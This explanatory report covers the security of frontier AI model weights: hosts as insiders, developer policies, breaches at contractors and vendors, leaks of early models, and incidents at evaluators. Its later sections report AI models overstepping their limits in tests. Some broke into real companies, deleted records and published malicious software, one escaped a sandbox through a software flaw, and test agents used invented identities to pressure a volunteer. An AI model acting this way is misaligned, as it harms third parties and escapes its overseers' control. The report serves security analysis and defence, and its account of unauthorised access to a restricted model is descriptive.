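A bribed technician is a more plausible thief than a host's leadership, so whether "insider" includes technicians matters more than whether it includes executives. If host technicians count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic hadn't promised to stop one who takes a bribe, and the unwillingness of Amazon's leaders to order a theft wouldn't protect the weights from that technician.

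### Are weights only as safe as the weakest host?

Habryka summed up his view by writing that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its hosts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five hosts hold readable copies, and each independently has a 1% chance of a successful theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one host is careless and has a 5% chance instead, that probability rises to 8.7%.

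The four good hosts add 3.7 percentage points to the careless host's 5%, so the weights are less safe than they would be at the careless host alone. The table shows how much different changes would help.

| Change | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| None: four hosts at 1%, one at 5% | 8.7% |
| One good host improves from 1% to 0.1% | 7.9% |
| The careless host improves from 5% to 1% | 4.9% |
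| The developer leaves the careless host | 3.9% |

Real hosts aren't independent, because they share software, suppliers and sometimes repair staff. If the whole 1% risk at each of five hosts came from the same flaw in a program they all used, a thief could get into either all of them or none, and the chance of a theft would be 1% instead of 4.9%. In practice, a shared flaw usually adds to each host's own weaknesses. If each host had its own 1% risk and there was a further 1% chance of a theft through a shared flaw, the total would be 5.9%, and dropping one host wouldn't remove the shared risk. Similarly, if one repair company serves three hosts, a single bribed technician may be able to enter all three hosts' buildings.

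Encryption that a host can't undo would lower the risk at every host. If it prevented nine in ten thefts, each host's risk would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the total risk across all five would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%. But if all five used the same type of chip, one flaw could disable the protection everywhere, and the total risk would return to 4.9% until someone fixed the flaw.

### Anthropic's policy in late 2026

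Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Habryka had suggested making an explicit exception for major hosts or, failing that, replacing the word "insider" or at least defining it clearly. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, doesn't list the attackers in scope, define "insider" or discuss cloud hosts, so it doesn't settle the question.

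Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that theft of weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument would hardly be weaker if Amazon's leaders secretly had a copy of the weights, so the new wording is close to Karnofsky's view of the risk.

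For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends stricter security, roughly at RAND's SL4, and wants to prevent even insiders with the greatest access from using the AI to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions it suggests are for employees and contractors, up to the chief executive. It adds that organisations under a credible industry-wide safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop models, so such a regime could one day exempt them, but the natural reading is that they would count as threats until one exists.

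Anthropic kept part of the old promise as a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets. It hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, explaining that these matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal servers. It aims to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027.

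Anthropic has had to weigh protection from hosts against other projects. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), the company considered studying the use of confidential computing throughout a model's development in February, but chose instead a small trial of isolated networks and a way to verify which weights had produced an answer. In the trial, it concentrated on the loss of productivity and gave less attention to physical controls, the part of network isolation that would restrain a host's technicians.

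The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. To meet this requirement, Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of weights. The law refers to unauthorised transfers of unreleased weights by internal or external parties, so it applies to a host's technician whether or not that person counts as an "insider". But each developer decides how much protection is enough.

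### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat hosts

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies and describes their security measures as ways to keep weights from "unauthorized actors". This phrase is ambiguous in the same way as "insider", because a host's technician may have permission to repair a server but not to read its memory. The twelve include Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind, but their policies mainly cover models they develop themselves. The protection of a tenant's weights depends on its contract with the host.

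OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists security controls instead of attackers. For its more dangerous models, OpenAI calls for strict access limits, independent audits and several layers of defence, including data-centre security and encryption. These controls also apply to hosted machines, but OpenAI doesn't promise that they would stop a host. OpenAI's position also differs from Anthropic's because Microsoft, its largest host, has contractual rights to OpenAI's technology and so wouldn't need to steal weights that it may already use.

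Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels. Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommends SL2 for most dangerous capabilities and higher levels for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Its treatment of cloud hosts therefore depends on RAND's requirements, which accept an ordinary commercial cloud at SL2. The definition of "insider" matters less to Google DeepMind because most of the people who run its machines work for its parent company.

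Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers was more specific than either of these frameworks, which is why Habryka could accuse the company of a breach. By dropping the list, Anthropic avoided the argument over what "insider" means, but it also removed a way for outsiders to check whether its security at a host was as good as promised.

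## Breaches at data-labelling contractors and software vendors

The argument over hosts concerns a kind of theft that has no public example. Data-labelling contractors and software vendors are much further from the weights, but their breaches are fairly well documented. Five came to light between July 2025 and October 2026. In one, outsiders used a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of what it could do in a cyberattack.

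### What labelling firms receive

After the first stage of training, developers rely heavily on people to improve a model by writing examples of good answers, choosing the better of two answers, or grading answers against a list of criteria. Developers hire firms such as Surge AI and Mercor to find these workers, who range from gig workers to doctors and lawyers.

A labelling firm needs the developer's instructions and prompts, and often the answers of a model that isn't public yet. Its staff also learn project names and deadlines, and some have accounts on the developer's systems. They seldom need the weights, because they only judge text on a screen or send queries to a model that runs on servers elsewhere.

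In July 2025 Business Insider found documents from Surge AI's work for Anthropic in a Google Drive folder that anyone with the link could open. One spreadsheet listed websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Claude. The approved list had more than 120 sites, including Harvard's and the Mayo Clinic's, according to the Tom's Guide article *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Other files described work to make Claude sound more human and cite documents more accurately, as quoted in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. Surge closed the folder shortly after Business Insider asked about it.

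According to the extract in Price (2025), *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, Surge created the spreadsheet and Anthropic said it hadn't known about it. If so, Anthropic could not have secured it. A developer can control who opens its own instructions, but contractors turn those instructions into checklists and examples and store these new documents wherever they keep their files.

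*Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes another document from the same firm, a guide for workers on subjects such as medical advice, violence and hate speech. Someone trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards could use such a guide to learn roughly where the chatbot is meant to refuse. A rival could learn how a developer's contractors define a good answer, but the guide would not help either of them obtain the weights.

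### The Mercor breach

Mercor is a much larger case. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a three-year-old supplier of training data whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was also a customer.

The attack on Mercor came through LiteLLM, a free software library that lets a company's programs send requests to many different AI models in the same format. On 24 March 2026, attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published two malicious releases of the library, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. LiteLLM's maintainers thought the attackers had probably got in through Trivy, a program that the maintainers used to scan for software flaws when building new releases.

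Many companies install new releases of such libraries automatically, so a malicious release can spread before anyone examines it. This one exposed passwords and keys. LiteLLM is an attractive target for stealing keys because it usually holds the ones that a company's programs use to query models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. A thief with such a key can use a model at the company's expense but can't download it.

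The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor called itself one of thousands of affected companies. A later count in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also includes 434,000 affected software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs.

An extortion group called Lapsus$ then offered what it said were 4 terabytes of Mercor's data for auction. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* lists the contents:

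| Claimed data | Size |
|---|---|
| Stored files, including video interviews and identity documents | 3 terabytes |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes |
| User database with CVs and personal details | 211 gigabytes |
| Data from Mercor's private network software | Not given |

More than three quarters of this data is about people who applied to or worked for Mercor. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the group also released a sample with Slack messages and support tickets. Many companies use Slack, a chat program, for internal discussion, so those messages are more likely than the interview videos to contain details of developers' projects.

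Mercor confirmed a breach but not this list, and Lapsus$, as an extortion group, has a reason to exaggerate. It's also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, because researchers linked the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP.

If the reported size is right, the thieves took about twice as much data as a 2-terabyte frontier model contains. If the labelling firm had held a copy of the weights, they could easily have taken that too.

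Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor, and other developers reconsidered theirs, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a repost of WIRED's report. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the thieves had obtained its training data, and said the breach didn't affect its users' data, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. Anthropic hadn't commented by then, but The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that it was also investigating. The same article mentions a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

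The developers worried mainly about their training methods, a kind of know-how that RAND studied separately from weights. One breach at Mercor could expose several developers' methods at once. None of the three companies reported a loss of weights.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, two weeks after the malicious LiteLLM releases, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement.

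Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. The source's account came with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model. How the group got in is less certain, because that depends mostly on what the source told Bloomberg.

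According to these reports, the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) explains that the group then guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. RUSI's experts would probably class this as credential theft, although the owner seems to have helped. The group avoided giving the model hacking tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

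Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication of any effect on its own systems or of activity outside the vendor's environment. It didn't describe the contractor's role or the guessed address. Anthropic made this statement in the first days of an investigation, so later findings could differ.

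The least certain part is whether the group used data from Mercor. SiliconANGLE reports that the group combined the contractor's credentials with details from the Mercor breach. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, also attributes the guess to information that hackers had obtained from Mercor. The Next Web, summarising the same Bloomberg story, mentions only the group's familiarity with Anthropic's conventions. Anthropic's quoted statement doesn't mention Mercor.

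The dates are consistent with the group having used Lapsus$'s sample, which was out by the start of April. But the group may not have needed it. Someone whose job was evaluating Anthropic's models could have learned the naming pattern there, and customers can see the names of released models. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Anthropic had earlier left details about Mythos in a public database, so the model's name was not secret either.

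The forum's members sent prompts to the model and received answers, but no published account suggests that they copied its weights. Because they did not have the weights, Anthropic could stop them from using the model by closing the account or changing the vendor's access.

They could have saved the answers and used them to train an imitation, but a small group can't easily collect enough of them. Ten people who each sent 200 prompts a day for two weeks would collect 28,000 exchanges, less than 0.2% of the 16 million that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories in February. Organised distillers are a greater concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a model in the Mythos class or its sister class, Fable.

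David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random forum had got access, China already had it too, but he offered no evidence for this. He argued more convincingly that the selected organisations probably had thousands of employees with access between them, so somebody was likely to share it.

### Two breaches through business software

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how software developers used the website for its API, the service through which programs query its models. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel with a deceptive text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), and exported information that identified some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI (2025) said that the stolen data included no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details, and that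 the attacker hadn't entered OpenAI's systems.

The Mixpanel data gave no access to any model. A thief would mainly use it to write convincing messages to OpenAI's customers, since a fake warning about an API account is more likely to fool someone who has one.

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of DOGE (the US government's short-lived cost-cutting department), gained deeper access to Anthropic's systems. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into internal systems through other companies' business software, according to a draft Cathedral report reviewed by The Washington Post. *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the information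 exposed.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. This included business contacts and some basic user account records, but not customers' conversations, source code or weights. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that some of the Slack messages were about advanced AI models. It also reports that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic then disabled the software until its supplier confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

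The two companies disagreed about how serious this was. Cathedral wrote that weaknesses in ordinary business software could compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security, broken the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

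Cathedral and Anthropic both had something to gain. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and one of its founders, a former Pentagon official, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic filed to go public on the day the story appeared. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although many companies have the same difficulty.

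Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. If that is right, the same team with the same tools found vendors' software much easier to break into. That comparison is more useful than the 12-hour figure, which leaves out the earlier attempts.

### What stood between these breaches and the weights

| Incident | Entry point | What was exposed | Weights reached? | Who noticed |
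|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI, reported July 2025 | Folder open to anyone with the link | Instructions to labellers and lists of websites | No | A reporter |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Deceptive text message to the vendor | Details of some OpenAI customers | No | Mixpanel |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Malicious LiteLLM releases | Personal data, source code and messages, by the extortion group's account | None reported | Unclear; the extortion group's claim came before Mercor's confirmation |
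| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractor's credentials and a guessed address | Use of an unreleased model | No | Bloomberg's source; Anthropic hasn't said whether it knew earlier |
| Cathedral, October 2026 | Flaws in outside business software | Internal messages, salaries and business contacts | No, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring, in part, and Cathedral itself |

Cathedral's is the only incident that Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have detected itself, and it took place partly inside Anthropic's systems. When a breach happens on a contractor's servers, the developer depends on the contractor to report it quickly.

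To get from this kind of data to the weights, an attacker would first need a working login to the developer's systems. As far as published accounts show, neither Surge's folder nor the Mixpanel data contained one. Stolen messages and source code are more dangerous because people sometimes paste passwords into them. But a stolen password is much less useful if the developer also requires a physical security key and accepts connections only from approved computers.

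A working login may not give an attacker access to the weights. Developers can keep the systems that store and run the weights on a separate network from email, sales and payroll, and require separate accounts for them. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems, but Anthropic says they did not reach source code or weights.

IT systems are the weak point in this separation. IT staff reset passwords and install software on employees' laptops. If they use the same tools for the engineers who work with weights, an intruder with access to those tools could get around the divide between the two networks. The public accounts of the Cathedral breach don't name the IT systems involved, so it's hard to judge how close the agents came to doing this. A developer can reduce the risk by using separate tools and administrators to manage those engineers' accounts and laptops.

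An attacker who got into the right network would also need permission to read the weights. The files are encrypted, and a key management system can release the key only to approved servers or require a second person's approval. The attacker would then have to get a very large file past the developer's limits on outgoing data.

The forum members who used Mythos Preview logged in to a service that accepts text and returns text, with no function for copying the model's files. To obtain the weights through it, they would have had to exploit a serious flaw in the software that runs the model. A developer can make such a flaw less useful to attackers by receiving customers' requests on different machines from those that hold the weights.

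These barriers protect the weights well only if they are independent. Suppose there are four independent barriers, and an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all four is one in 10,000. But if a single administrator's account opens three of them, and the attacker has a one in ten chance of taking over that account, the chance rises to one in 100.

A compromised library such as LiteLLM could give attackers a more direct route to model weights. A developer's engineers install hundreds of outside libraries, some of them on the machines that process weights. A malicious release on one of those machines would already be inside the protected network, past most of the barriers that stopped the other intruders. No developer has reported that the March releases ran on such machines. But RAND's experts rated outside code among the most promising routes for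 an attacker, and the LiteLLM attack shows that a single stolen account can affect many organisations.

The developer can protect itself by using only library versions it has already checked, and by waiting some days before adopting a new one. Machines that process weights can build their software from an internal store of approved code instead of fetching it from the internet. If these machines also can't open connections to the outside, malicious code that gets in has no easy way to send anything out.

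By 30 March, LiteLLM's maintainers had also rebuilt their release process, with isolated environments and stricter checks. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists digital fingerprints of the releases they had audited, so users can confirm they have a safe copy. But the fingerprints wouldn't have helped on 24 March, because the malicious files came from the official source.

### Narrowing contractors' and vendors' access

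The simplest remedy is the one for the Mythos incident: a server should check whether each account has permission to use the model it requests, and refuse by default. With that check in place, guessing the address would have gained the group nothing unless the contractor already had permission to use Mythos. Random addresses and project code names also help, because they make it harder to find a model or to tell which developer a stolen document belongs to. But people who work on a project soon learn what its code name stands for, so such secrecy can't replace a permission check.

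Contractors should each have their own account. If ten people share a password, the logs can't show which of them used the model, and the firm has to change the password for everyone whenever one of them leaves. A physical security key makes an account harder to lend, since it can't be sent in a message like a password. The account holder could still type in prompts for friends, so the developer also needs to watch for unusual use, such as an evaluator's account that is active every evening on subjects unrelated to the evaluator's project.

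Accounts should also expire automatically. Suppose a labelling firm has 10,000 contractors at any time and each stays for three months, so 40,000 leave in a year. If the firm forgets to close 1% of their accounts, 400 stay open. An account set to expire when the project ends, unless someone approves an extension each time, closes even if nobody remembers it. Prompt removal wouldn't have stopped the Mythos group, however, because the contractor reportedly still had the job.

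Requiring contractors to work on managed machines, which the developer or the labelling firm configures and monitors, would block many logins with stolen passwords, but it is the most expensive of these measures. Laptops for 40,000 people at $1,000 each would cost $40 million, and many labellers work only a few hours a week. A developer could reserve managed machines for the few hundred people who see unreleased models, and let everyone else work in a restricted browser session that blocks downloads. Someone could still photograph the screen, but couldn't copy thousands of documents at once.

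A developer can limit what a breach at a labelling firm exposes by keeping instructions and prompts on its own platform, where it can see who opens them, and by requiring the firm to delete any working copies when a project ends. Surge's folder suggests that the contract should also specify where the firm may store documents it writes itself.

For business software, the developer needs a list of every outside application connected to its systems and what each can read. A tool that schedules sales calls doesn't need access to engineers' messages. The developer can set connections to expire, as contractors' accounts can, and practise for having to switch off an application, which Anthropic had to do in October. It can also send vendors less data. Mixpanel could have measured how people used OpenAI's website even if each customer had been identified by a random number instead of a name or email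 address.

Much labelling doesn't require live access to the model. If the task is to compare answers, the developer can generate them in advance and send only the text, so the contractor has no account on an unreleased model that someone could borrow or steal. Testers who have to react to what the model does still need live access, and their mistakes can have other consequences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured third-party test environment let Claude models get onto the internet.

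## Leaks and failures among early-access recipients and evaluators

Some early-access recipients have copies of model weights, unlike the labelling firms and software vendors breached in 2025 and 2026, which were not known to have any. Meta gave a complete model to outsiders in 2023, and Mistral had done the same by early 2024. Both models ended up on the public internet. Outside evaluators now mostly test models by sending them queries, so their failures in 2026 caused problems other than leaked weights. A thief used models at an evaluator's expense, and models under test attacked real companies.

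### Two models that leaked through authorised recipients

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence and whose applications it approved case by case. Meta sent them a link to download the files, so they had readable copies on their own machines. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, and the four together took up about 235 gigabytes.

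About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent pass pieces of it to each other, so closing one server can't stop the spread. Another person proposed adding the torrent to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Within weeks, hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops.

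Meta asked websites to remove copies and download tools but defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It didn't publicly name a leaker. A personal download link can show who downloaded the files, but if every recipient gets identical files, a copy found online doesn't show which recipient leaked it. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of a leak. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

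On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral, a French developer, offered only as an online service. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

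The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each parameter with fewer bits, and its largest file was only about 50 gigabytes. Mensch suggested on the upload page that the user might credit Mistral, rather than demanding the copy's removal. Hobbyists converted the files into a format suited to further training and built new models from them, although the conversion couldn't restore the precision lost in quantisation.

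Mensch also said that the copy had a watermark. A watermark in weights is a pattern of small changes that hardly affects a model's answers but that its developer can recognise later. If each customer's copy has a different pattern, the developer can trace a leaked copy to the customer that received it. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral's watermark worked this way or whether it had helped the company identify the employee. A thief could try to weaken the pattern by retraining the model, or compare two customers' copies to find where they differ. Even a perfect watermark identifies the source only after a leak, so it protects the weights mainly by deterring people who know about it.

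In July 2024 a full copy of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, leaked online about a day before its release. It isn't clear who posted it. The harm was small because Meta was about to publish the weights itself.

Meta chose its recipients for their research and Mistral chose its customers for their business, but in both cases one careless person with a copy could leak the model. If each recipient had a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with ten recipients and over 99% with 1,000. These leaks needed no hacking skill, because the recipients already had files they could read and copy.

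### What evaluators can reach now

Developers keep tighter control over the weights when they invite outsiders to test closed models. Many of these tests involve AI agents, which combine a model with a program that carries out the model's commands. The evaluator usually runs the program and a practice network on its own machines, while the weights stay with the developer or its host. The program and the model exchange text through the developer's API.

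The table summarises published accounts of five evaluators. Two are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR and Apollo Research are research organisations, and Irregular is an Israeli security company.

| Evaluator | Queries | Hidden reasoning or internals | Copy of closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes, with some safety filters off | Varies by project | None reported |
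| CAISI | Yes, before and after release | Not specified | None reported |
| METR | Yes, including unreleased models | Hidden reasoning, and some facts about architecture and training | Not among the data METR lists |
| Apollo Research | Yes, including unreleased models | Hidden reasoning in some projects | None reported |
| Irregular | Yes, before release | Not specified | None reported |

Hidden reasoning is the text that a model writes for itself before it answers, and it can reveal a plan that the answer leaves out. A model's internals are the numbers it calculates while producing the text. Reading them requires much closer access than reading hidden reasoning.

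AISI has unusually permissive access, but it still only queries the models, at least in its cybersecurity tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking, to find out what a model can do. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements that gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The announcement didn't specify how extensive that access was. In 2025 the government refocused CAISI on national security, including hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, as Hurel and colleagues note.

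Of the five, METR has published the most about what it holds. METR (2026) lists access keys to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and hidden reasoning. METR also holds confidential facts about architectures, training, release dates and internal incidents. Anthropic has let METR read an unredacted report on the risk that an Anthropic model might sabotage the company's work, according to METR's review (METR, 2026). A thief could learn a good deal about a developer's methods from such material without getting closer to a working copy of the model.

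Developers occasionally give an outsider deeper access. In 2024 Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, employee-level access, which led to a published study, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Such access needn't include a copy of the weights, since a developer can restrict those to a small part of its staff.

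Governments aren't guaranteed access either. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can cut off an evaluator because it distrusts the evaluator's security or because it wants to avoid unwelcome findings.

### Thieves go after an evaluator

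METR had two security incidents in early 2026 that show evaluators' access is valuable to criminals. In March, someone stole a key for querying public models from a server that one of METR's researchers had set up privately. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, so the thief got none. But the thief used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

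METR took so long to notice partly because its normal work looks like abuse. Its tests send enormous numbers of queries and often trigger error messages about usage limits, so staff had learned to ignore these messages. The credits were free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it, and it had no way to put a spending limit on the key. After discovering the theft, METR cancelled its credentials on the server, told the developer and tightened its rules on using private machines for METR's work.

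In early May attackers began a sustained campaign against METR, probing its public systems and trying to deceive its staff. A tip suggested that they wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished test data readable through a public website. The database also held some sensitive model outputs that should not have been there. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR concluded from its records that the attackers had briefly tried the same page but hadn't found the flaw.

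METR believes that the attackers didn't get any sensitive information in either incident. In March this was because METR kept sensitive work separate from ordinary work, and the affected researcher had no access to the sensitive work. In May that separation had partly failed, and METR was lucky. It has since moved its public websites onto separate infrastructure and hired a head of security. METR, a small research organisation, had previously operated for years without a head of security while it had access to several developers' unreleased models.

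### The misconfigured tests at Irregular

Irregular, whose customers include several of the largest developers, builds simulated companies and networks and tests whether a model can break into them. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find hidden information on another machine. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

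In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broken into real systems.

| Model | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials from a company, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and deleted records |
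| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into one company's application and stopped on realising it was real |
| An OpenAI model | Broke into a real website and used credentials it found to operate the site |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into an unnamed organisation's systems |

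On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The AI-assisted search missed some transcripts, and in August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic counts seven runs across the four incidents.

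Meta gave fewer details and didn't name the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* credits The Information with identifying it. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta decides to approve tests with weaker safeguards and whether it can detect unusual behaviour as it happens.

The cause in each case was an open internet connection. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's review. Irregular says the connection was unintended in these tests, but realistic tests sometimes need one because real attackers use the internet. The two companies could therefore easily have made different assumptions about the same test, though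 neither has explained exactly who had agreed to what.

Irregular had also invented a company for one exercise whose name turned out to match a real web address. Some models looking for the fictional target found the real one and attacked it. Irregular says this happened with models from several of its customers. Its other precautions also missed the error because the attacks were rare and came late in long runs. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count was six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

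Critics thought Irregular had revealed too little. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that Irregular treated several attacks as one incident because they had the same cause. Irregular did not give the total number of attacks. It also said it had no evidence that any customer's systems were breached. This is reassuring for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but it does not cover the companies their models attacked.

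Nobody has reported that any model weights left a developer in these incidents. Anthropic says that the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and that Claude never tried to copy itself out. Still, an error by one supplier, Irregular, affected three competing developers within months, much as a flaw in a widely used server component can. If Irregular had held readable copies of their models, an equally simple mistake could have exposed all three sets of weights.

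### Two similar incidents elsewhere

Some reports have confused the Irregular cases with a July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026), for example, includes the intrusion among the cases involving Irregular. OpenAI (2026) attributes the intrusion to an internal test on its own research systems, and says in a separate statement (OpenAI, 2026) that its incident at Irregular was unrelated.

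The Hugging Face case is more worrying for weight security than anything at Irregular, because an agent that can move between machines inside a developer's network is much closer to the weights than one on an evaluator's server. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They were looking for the answers to their test, and OpenAI hasn't reported that they accessed any weights.

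AISI had its own incident in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

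AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The agents didn't break out of the isolated machines or attack AISI's own systems. A government evaluator can therefore misjudge what a new model will do with an open connection, even if its monitoring is better than a private evaluator's.

### How developers and evaluators changed the tests

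Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Every organisation that tests such models with weaker safeguards now has to commit to several practices, which Anthropic set out in August:

- The test environment has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model's API.
- The evaluator keeps the API keys outside that environment and checks the configuration before every evaluation.
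- The evaluator first asks the model to look for ways out, under close supervision, and confirms that the exercise has a solution.
- The instructions state which systems the model may attack, and they forbid internet use instead of claiming that there is no internet.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

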